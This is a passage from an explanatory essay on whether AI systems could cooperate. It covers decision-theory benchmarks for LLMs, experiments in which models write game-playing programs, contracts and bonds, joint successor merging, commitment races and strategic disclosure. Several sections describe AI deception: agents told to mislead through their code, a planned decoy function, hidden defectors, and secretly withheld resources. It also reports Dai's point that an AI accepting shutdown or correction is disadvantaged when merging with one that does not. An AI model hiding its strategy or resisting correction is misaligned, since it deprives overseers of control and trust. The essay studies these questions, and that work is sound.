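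It is also hard to tell which decision theory a model follows. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* reports that models current in early 2026 took one box in Newcomb's Problem and chose to smoke in the Smoking Lesion, where smoking is harmless but is a symptom of a condition that causes cancer. A TDT agent would make both choices, but an EDT agent might too, if it had already learned from its urge to smoke everything that smoking would reveal about its health.

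Emery Cooper, who checked the DTBench answers, found that Claude Opus 4.7 didn't consistently follow EDT or functional decision theory either. Excluding some questions that Cooper considered ambiguous, Opus didn't fully agree with EDT on 17 of the attitude questions. The two theories recommend the same answer on 13 of those, so a preference for functional decision theory can't explain the disagreement there. One of the 13 was a disguised version of the Smoking Lesion, and Opus gave the answer that corresponds to not smoking.

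The ambiguous questions can lower a model's EDT score even if the model doesn't favor CDT. *Opus 4.7 Part 1* includes an example in which an assistant notices that a training program will make an AI act more as CDT recommends, and the model is asked whether the assistant must warn the programmer. Opus answered no all four times, and the benchmark counts that as the CDT answer. But someone who rejects CDT could easily think the assistant has no duty to warn.

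Even a clear answer may poorly predict how a model will act. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* cautions that a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, and that different phrasing might change its answers. Taking one box also doesn't commit anyone to cooperating with strangers, as Dai's own position illustrates.

### Programs that models write to play for them

Models that can read and write programs could cooperate using the same methods as programs that see each other's code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well models do this.

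The researchers first showed each model one of 239 programs that people had written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked it to predict whether the program would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player that always cooperates. To stop models from relying on descriptive names, they removed the comments and disguised the programs' names. In the hardest version, they also replaced nearly every other name in the code with a meaningless string.

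The most accurate model, OpenAI's o4-mini, got 88% right when only the comments and program names were missing, and 84% in the hardest version. Models that didn't reason by default improved greatly when asked to think step by step. Mistral Small, for example, rose from 40% to 80% on the original programs. All the models were less accurate at predicting programs that make random choices.

In the model of verification with an error rate, a check that misses 12% of cheats would often be good enough to deter cheating. But a cheater would look for a program that the other side misreads, not submit a typical one from a public library, and the test included no programs written to fool a reader.

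The question is also narrower than the one a conditional cooperator has to answer. A program that always cooperates and one that copies its opponent's last move both pass the test, though only the second would punish a defector. PrudentBot would fail because it exploits players that always cooperate, even though it cooperates with FairBot and copies of itself.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had Kimi K2, an earlier Kimi model, write programs to play against each other with the standard payoffs. Each match was a Prisoner's Dilemma of ten rounds. After a match, both sides saw the opponent's code and the results, and wrote new programs for the next one, for ten matches in all. During a match, each program also received its opponent's current code. The researchers repeated the experiment ten times for each pairing of three kinds of agent, all of which they told to maximize their own score:

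- Cooperative agents were to do so as cooperatively as possible and to defend themselves if necessary.
- Deceptive agents could mislead their opponents, including through the appearance of their code.
- Plain maximizers had no further instructions about cooperation or deception.

Another model, GPT-4o, classified the programs. The cooperative agents mostly wrote defenses against what the opponent had done before, and sometimes copied its code. They rarely tried to exploit anyone. The deceptive agents tried exploitation most often and were the only ones to use feints often, but they gained little from these tactics and didn't substantially outscore their opponents. Every kind of agent tended to do best against the cooperative agents, which scored somewhat lower than the other two kinds when playing against them.

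The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first match and much less after that. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they also became simpler, as the agents settled on variants of tit-for-tat. This is sensible in a ten-round game, because a program can respond to its opponent's earlier moves. It can't do that in a one-shot game, so the first match is the best guide to how a model would approach one, though even in that match a program could retaliate in the second round.

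One deceptive agent planned to disguise its strategy but didn't carry out the disguise, which shows how far the models were from the hidden exceptions that worried Dai. It was playing the Coin Game, in which two players collect colored coins on a grid and can hurt each other by taking the wrong color. The agent planned to predict its opponent's next step and choose the best reply. It intended to hide this with a decoy function that looked like a simple rule and a misleading comment about the program. The program it wrote contained neither, and its prediction of the opponent was visible under names such as "score_after". It also relied on a rule taken from the opponent's previous program without checking the current code, so the plan could have failed if the opponent had changed its rule.

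In a separate experiment, DeepSeek-V3 wrote programs meant to cooperate with similar programs. The two sides wrote their code independently, so an exact-match test like CliqueBot's would have failed, and then played 20 rounds. Across ten runs, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves, and after a round in which both cooperated, both cooperated again 305 times out of 306. But the instructions suggested falling back on a policy such as tit-for-tat when the comparison was inconclusive, so some of the cooperation may have come from repetition and not from any similarity the programs detected. The instructions also suggested counting words such as "cooperate" and "defect" in the other program, a test that a hidden defector could easily pass.

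Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner calculated what would happen if agents that earned more than average became more common. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the population could become all cooperative or all deceptive, depending on the starting mix. In the Coin Game, the plain maximizers always took over. So readable code didn't always make the cooperative agents win, even though the researchers assumed that every program was genuine.

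### Repeated games

If a model cooperates because its opponent could retaliate, its play in repeated games is a poor guide to how it would play a one-shot game. In Singh (2025), *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, models did about as well as the best of 240 classical strategies. They also detected changes in an opponent's strategy within a few rounds, which a one-shot game gives them no chance to do.

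The last round of a game with a known length is more informative, because nobody can retaliate after it. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 models in ten-round games with randomized labels for the two options. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated until round 9 and defected in round 10, so the prospect of retaliation seems to have affected its choices. It cooperated 56.8% of the time overall. GPT-5 Nano applied the dominance argument throughout and cooperated only 1.5% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time, and did so even after the other player defected.

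Developers differed widely here too. Anthropic's models all cooperated between 69% and 72% of the time, so knowing that Anthropic made a model helps a lot in predicting its move. Google's models ranged from 8% to 57%.

Changing partners every round also weakens the threat of retaliation. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared people and several openly available models in games with fixed and shuffled partners. People cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% with shuffled ones. No model's cooperation rate fell by more than five percentage points. Qwen cooperated in every round under both conditions, and Phi's rate rose from 28% to 50% with shuffled partners.

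In Li and Shirado's repeated public goods game, groups of four GPT-4o models earned an average of 3,932 points over ten rounds, and groups of four o1 models earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by taking advantage of GPT-4o's contributions, but GPT-4o contributed less as the game went on. The models didn't know how many rounds there would be.

### Cooperation without a strategic reason

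People cooperated about half as often when they could no longer expect to meet the same partner again, which suggests that much of their cooperation was strategic. Qwen's cooperation does not appear to be strategic in this way. A model that cooperates regardless of what its partner is likely to do resembles CooperateBot, and PrudentBot or a hidden defector would exploit it.

Training for helpfulness is a likely cause of this cooperation. Companies reward models for being considerate to the people they talk to, and a request to share points with a stranger seems to call for the same behavior. Cooperation that comes from this training isn't evidence for the symmetry argument, and it might not survive in an AI that had a strong goal of its own. Yudkowsky introduced the paperclip maximizer to rule out this kind of kindness.

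The points in these games are also fictional. Nothing happens to GPT-4o if it ends up with 0 instead of 200, and a model with no use for points gives up nothing by cooperating. Telling a model to maximize its score, as Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did, brings the game closer to a real dilemma, but the model may still treat it as an exercise. Points did matter in the Kimi experiment, where they determined which responses training reinforced, and they favored defection.

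Defection in an experiment is equally open to other explanations. The Prisoner's Dilemma is a standard textbook example, and a model that recognizes it may simply give the textbook answer. Using neutral labels such as "Option A" or a story about market stalls doesn't prevent this. Running the same prompt 100 times reduces the effect of chance but not of the wording. Cooperation rates varied enough between wordings that the Kimi researchers could choose training prompts with different initial rates.

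A conditional cooperator should cooperate with a copy of itself and defect against a partner whose choice is unrelated to its own. To test whether a model does this, researchers have to vary what the model is told about its partner and keep everything else the same. The experiment by Kundu and colleagues is the most informative by this standard, but its results were mixed because some models cooperated even when the similarity score came only from coin tosses.

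## Contracts, joint successors and failures that verification does not prevent

Two AIs that can't predict each other's choices may still be able to change the game. If each faces a large enough penalty for defecting, or if a single new agent makes both moves, the dilemma disappears and neither AI needs to know how the other reasons.

### Bonds that make defection unprofitable

Suppose each AI deposits a bond worth F with a third party before the game, and gets it back only if it cooperates. Against a cooperator, an AI gets 3 by cooperating and 5 − F by defecting. Against a defector, it gets 0 by cooperating and 1 − F by defecting. If F is above 2, cooperating is better in both cases. Even a CDT agent will then cooperate with an unfamiliar AI without reading its code.

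Somebody still has to see who defected, so verification shifts from the program to the act. Suppose the third party catches a defector with probability m and wrongly punishes a cooperator with probability e. A defector then loses mF on average and a cooperator loses eF, so the bond deters defection if

(m − e)F > 2.

If m is 80% and e is 5%, F must be above about 2.67, and each cooperator loses an average of about 0.13 per game to mistakes. If the third party can't distinguish defectors from cooperators at all, no bond is large enough to deter defection. *Payment Schemes from Limited Information with Applications in Distributed Computing* (2021) describes a scheme of this kind that repays deposits according to imperfect evidence of how people played. The scheme requires known limits on how often that evidence is wrong.

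The third party could be a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain (a record that many computers maintain together). According to *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025), nobody can change such a program once it is in place, and it can hold deposits and pay them out by fixed rules. This can make cooperation an equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A smart contract works best when the moves are payments, because the blockchain records those itself. The blockchain has no record of who seized the disease-curing substance in Yudkowsky's example, so the two sides would need an inspector they both trusted. A deposit also won't deter an AI that could use its gains from defecting to overpower whoever holds it.

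A commitment has to bind both sides at once. If only A posts a bond, A will cooperate and B can safely defect and get 5. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2005 result by the economists Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie that promises of payment don't produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma when each player makes them alone. A contract that takes effect only when both sign avoids this problem. It is still an equilibrium for both to refuse, because A gains nothing by signing if B won't. But A loses nothing by signing either, so two AIs that understand the contract have little reason to refuse it.

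The AIs may still disagree about the contract's terms. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) proved that if AIs can choose from a rich enough set of contracts, every equilibrium in which their plans remain rational at each stage maximizes their total payoff. Tewolde and colleagues point out that contract rules with this property can divide the gains very unequally. For example, if A can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it can propose that both cooperate and that B pays it 1.9. B would then get 1.1, more than the 1 it would get if both defected, and A would get 4.9.

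### Contracts between current AI agents

Language models can already write contracts that work. Tewolde and colleagues told six models to maximize their own points in four games, including a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Without contracts, the newer models nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned first. GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Li and Shirado's models, which were not told to maximize their own points, were often far more cooperative.

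In another condition, each model proposed a contract that set payments between the players for particular moves. The models voted on the proposals, and the winning contract took effect if everyone accepted it. On average, contracts achieved 80% of the possible gain from cooperation, compared with 59% for repeating the game with the same partner. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 81% of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting whatever the other player did. In a calculation where the more successful models became more common, cooperation became almost complete with contracts and nearly vanished without them.

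The models usually justified their moves by their own payoffs. A paperclip maximizer would have the same reason to keep such a contract, so the result is more relevant to AIs with nothing in common than cooperation that comes from training for helpfulness would be.

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) studied a game in which one player has to help first and rely on the other to help later. Two copies of the same model crossed a board of red and blue squares, paying a chip of the matching color to enter each square. One player started with all the red chips and the other with all the blue ones. They could promise to pay for each other's later moves, but nothing enforced these promises. On average, the models failed to keep 32% of them when they came due, either by choice or because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1%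 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for a small Qwen model.

The form of the contract made a large difference to how often both players finished. In one version, a separate model turned the players' agreement into a list of squares and payments, and the game made the payments automatically. On boards where neither player could finish alone, both finished in 79% of games, compared with 61% without a contract. In another version, the separate model reread the players' negotiation before each move and decided whether the agreement covered that move. Both players finished in only 46% of these games. Their agreements covered about as many squares as in the first version, usually slightly too few to finish, but they arranged fewer additional trades to make up the difference.

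On boards where only one player could finish alone, automatic contracts raised the weaker player's score by 68% but made no significant difference to the stronger player's. A strong AI that looked after its own interests more carefully might demand better terms or refuse to sign.

In both experiments, the researchers supplied the enforcement, so the models didn't have to find a third party they could trust and had no way to take back a payment. Two AIs that met as strangers, or that were each stronger than any available third party, would first have to find an enforcer they could trust and a way to make payments irreversible.

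### Merging into a joint successor

AIs could avoid the need for lasting enforcement by merging. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compares trading and merging as ways for companies to cooperate. Trading requires companies to bargain, enforce contracts and accept that each side knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these costs but adds agency costs, the losses that arise when managers and employees put their own interests before the owners'.

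Two AIs could merge by building a joint successor that pursues a weighted average of their goals, then handing over everything they own. The successor would have no interests of its own, so the merger would have no agency costs, and the AIs would need to check only once, while building it, that it will pursue the agreed goal. Dai thought this would be much easier than finding out what program an existing AI runs. He suggested that a whole society of AIs might merge voluntarily until only one remained.

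In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the joint successor makes both moves. If it gives weight w to A's payoff and 1 − w to B's, it values mutual cooperation at 3, mutual defection at 1, defection by A alone at 5w and defection by B alone at 5(1 − w). It chooses mutual cooperation if w is between 0.4 and 0.6. If w is 0.7, it has A defect while B cooperates, because 3.5 is more than 3. B would get 0, so it would not agree to merge on those terms. The AIs therefore have to agree on the weights before they can merge, including how to compare a paperclip with a human life.

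Sometimes no weighting of two AIs' goals is acceptable to both. In Dai (2008), *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, one AI succeeds if at least 60% of the universe becomes paperclips, and another if at least 60% becomes staples. A successor that weights the two goals equally will pursue only the one more likely to succeed, even if the difference is tiny, and the AI whose goal is dropped will refuse to merge. Both might accept a successor that chooses between the goals by tossing a coin. But an agent that maximizes a weighted average of the goals never values a coin toss above the better of the two options, so a successor that prefers the toss can't be such an agent.

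Different beliefs can also prevent a merger. In Dai's second example, two AIs find a locked safe whose contents are worth 3 to each of them. Trying a combination uses resources worth 2. Each AI is 90% sure it knows the combination, but they have different ones in mind. Acting alone, each would expect 2.7 from trying its own. A successor that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45% chance and expect only 1.35 from trying either, so it would leave the safe shut. Both AIs can foresee this, so they don't merge. Dai concluded that merging AIs may have to build something other than a standard expected utility maximizer.

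Dai still thought merging would be important despite these difficulties. In 2019 he argued that AIs would probably coordinate much more easily, and on a larger scale, than people can, for example by building joint successors with compromise goals. He also saw a problem for AI safety. An AI that lets people shut it down or change it may be unable to merge with one that doesn't, which would put it at a disadvantage.

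### Merging and proving code need the same technology

Dai later observed that two AIs meeting for the first time would need the same technology, which Dai called secure joint construction, to merge as to prove what code they run. Under Freeman's method of proof, each AI rebuilds itself while the other watches, and in a merger they build one new agent together.

He described a simple model of it. Each AI submits a program to a construction service that both trust, and the service builds one machine for each distinct program. Each AI then chooses whether to hand its resources to a machine, which will make its move for it. Suppose both submit the same program, which cooperates if both AIs have handed over their resources and defects otherwise. If both hand them over, each gets 3. If only B does, the machine defects on B's behalf and A gets at most 1. Neither AI gains by holding back, and neither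 has to predict how a different program will behave, because both submitted the same one.

In the model, an AI either hands over its resources or visibly keeps them. A real AI could secretly keep some, as in Freeman's method, and leave them to a second successor that serves that AI alone. Each AI might gain by doing this whether or not the other did, and the handover would then be a Prisoner's Dilemma too. The danger is smaller if the joint successor is far stronger than anything either side could hide, but a small hidden force could still do a lot of harm if attacking is much easier than defending.

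Critics of Dai's 2019 argument doubted that AIs would have an advantage over people. People have bodies, so it's hard for them to hide from a court. An AI that can copy itself to any computer could break an agreement and survive where nobody can punish it. This is a strong objection to agreements that rely on later punishment, but it matters less for a bond, because the third party already has the deposit.

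Another objection is that AIs may have no explicit goals to combine. Nobody can copy a goal out of a neural network and average it with another. Dai replied that AIs might find the parts of their networks that evaluate outcomes and average the outputs of those parts, or they might negotiate a compromise in ordinary terms and build a successor from scratch to pursue it. The first suggestion assumes that the networks have such parts and that an AI can separate them from the rest. The second avoids that assumption but requires both sides to confirm that the successor has the goal they agreed on. If the successor is a large neural network, confirming its goal is as hard as predicting whether such a network will cooperate.

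A different critic said that deciding how to split the gains is a big obstacle to human cooperation and that AIs would face it too. Dai thought that enforcement was usually the bigger problem and gave an example. Suppose everyone knows that country A would have a 90% chance of conquering country B, and that a war would cost each of them $1 trillion. They could save the money by rolling a ten-sided die instead. But if A lost the roll, it would still have good reason to attack, so B's chance of being conquered would rise to 99%. B therefore has no reason to agree to the roll unless something forces A to respect the result.

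Verification and joint construction could supply that force, but two AIs that can prove everything about their programs may still fail to agree on how to divide the gains.

### Demands that collide

Suppose two designers can read each other's programs and know that the programs are genuine. One option is a fair program, which always cooperates with another fair program. The other is a demanding program, which defects a quarter of the time against a program that always cooperates with it, and always defects against any other.

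If A's program is demanding and B's gives in by always cooperating, A gets 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 5 = 3.5 and B gets 0.75 × 3 = 2.25. B would get only 1 by defecting, so suppose that fair programs give in to demands.

| | B's program is fair | B's program is demanding |
|---|---|---|
| **A's program is fair** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 2.25, B gets 3.5 |
| **A's program is demanding** | A gets 3.5, B gets 2.25 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

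Two demanding programs defect against each other, even though each can read the other perfectly and each designer would have preferred any other result in the table. The designers are now playing Chicken rather than a Prisoner's Dilemma. Chicken is named after the contest in which two drivers race toward each other and the first to swerve loses. Each designer wants to make a demand unless the other makes one, in which case they would rather give in.

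Let z be the probability that B's program is demanding. A expects 3 − 0.75z if it submits a fair program and 3.5 − 2.5z if it submits a demanding one, so the demanding program is better for A if z is below 2/7, or about 29%. If both designers submit a demanding program with probability 2/7, both programs are demanding about 8% of the time, and each designer gets about 2.79 on average.

Greedier demands make collisions more common. If a demanding program defects half the time against a cooperator, it gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1.5. Giving in then yields so little that a designer does better by making the demand unless z is above 2/3. When z is 2/3, the demands collide 44% of the time and each designer averages only 2.

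A program can protect itself from unfair demands by giving in to them only some of the time. Yudkowsky has proposed such a rule for agents that disagree about what is fair. Suppose B accepts the demand for 3.5 with probability r and otherwise defects. A's expected payoff is then 3.5r + (1 − r), or 1 + 2.5r, which is less than 3 if r is below 0.8, so A gains nothing by making the demand. If A makes it anyway, B still gets about 2. But B has to adopt this rule, and A has to know about it, before A settles on a demand.

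### Races to commit first

If A can fix its demand and prove that it has done so before B decides, B's best response is to give in. B has the same incentive to commit before A. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argues in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) that agents that choose purely by expected consequences can therefore end up racing to commit first. In Chicken, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins, but if both do it at the same time, they crash.

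The outcome depends on what each agent knows when it commits, not on when it commits. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AIs think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. They use different formulas for a fair division, so each regards the other's reasonable request as bullying. By the time they meet, many years later, they are already committed to all-out war.

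An obvious objection is that intelligent AIs would foresee this. Kokotajlo replied that they would all benefit from thinking longer before committing, but that each gains by committing first, before it has thought much. He also wasn't reassured that people rarely fight to the death over such things, because people can't take on lifelong commitments at will, while an AI may only have to alter its code. Still, he wasn't certain that commitment races were a big problem, and Yudkowsky thinks superintelligent AIs would very probably avoid them.

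The 2025 essay *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that a superintelligent AI could resist pressure from another AI's commitments by making its own before simulating that AI. Its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought the proposal might stop a small overlap between two demands from turning into a disaster.

Verification can worsen a race to commit first. The better an AI can prove its commitments, the more it gains by making them early, because the other side won't give in to a commitment it doesn't believe. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) gives the example of two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a contested resource. If verification takes time, both may make this commitment before either learns of the other's. Each could promise to back down if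 the demands conflict, but that would invite the other to demand more, so each may keep its demand unconditional.

The center, a research organization that studies conflict between AIs, works on a remedy called a safe Pareto improvement. This is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. For example, each program could keep its original demand but add an instruction for what to do if the demands conflict. Two programs with conflicting demands might then toss a shared coin to decide whether both cooperate or both defect, which would give each an average of 2 instead of 1.

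This helps if the designers make the same demands as before, but making collisions less harmful also makes demands less risky. If a collision yields 2, making the demand is better whenever z is below 2/3, up from 2/7. If both designers randomize at the new rate, each averages 2.5, less than the 2.79 they got when collisions were worse. The center recognizes this danger and expects AIs to accept such an arrangement only if it doesn't encourage higher demands, but how to guarantee that is an open question.

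### The risks of disclosure

Disclosure can also weaken an AI's bargaining position. Suppose B reads A's program before writing its own and finds that A will accept any payoff above 1. B can then insist on defecting 60% of the time while A always cooperates, which gives B 4.2 and leaves A with 1.2. A would do better to prove that it will cooperate without revealing the lowest payoff it would accept.

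An AI can't always hide its strength by keeping quiet. If every AI can easily prove how strong it is, the strongest will do so. The others then look weaker on average, so the strongest of them will prove its strength too, and so on until only the weakest remain silent. Jesse Clifton, Samuel Martin and Anthony DiGiovanni discuss this argument in a 2022 series on conflict between AGIs, AIs with general abilities at least comparable to people's. In one part of the series, *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton writes that the argument fails when an AI can't prove its strength without also exposing a weakness.

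For example, A might have a secret weapon that gives it a 70% chance of winning a war. If it could prove this to B, they could replace the war with a lottery that A wins 70% of the time. But the proof would show B how the weapon works, and B could use that knowledge to counter the weapon. A might therefore reveal it only if B first commits to the lottery and to not using what it learns.

DiGiovanni and Clifton proved in 2023 that agents able to make such conditional disclosures and commitments always have an efficient equilibrium, one with no alternative that all of them would prefer. According to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, DiGiovanni and Clifton's programs extend the ε-grounded FairBot. Each program simulates the others once, then either plays its part in the agreed outcome or punishes a player that deviated. The result assumes that the agents can prove what they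 disclose, and it doesn't guarantee that they will choose an efficient equilibrium.

Clifton suggests that AIs could send copies of themselves to inspect each other. The copies would report back only what the original AIs needed to reach a deal. This limits what each side reveals only if neither can take away the other's copy and study it, so they would need a secure place for the inspection, such as a neutral arena.

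Even very capable AIs may be unable to meet these conditions. Clifton notes that an AI might have to spend a long time redesigning itself before others could read it, and might fall dangerously far behind its rivals in the meantime. Early AIs might be able to start a destructive conflict before they can inspect an opponent or build a successor. How willing a vast civilization of AIs is to fight may depend on so many details that others could find out only by running simulations that take a lot of computation.
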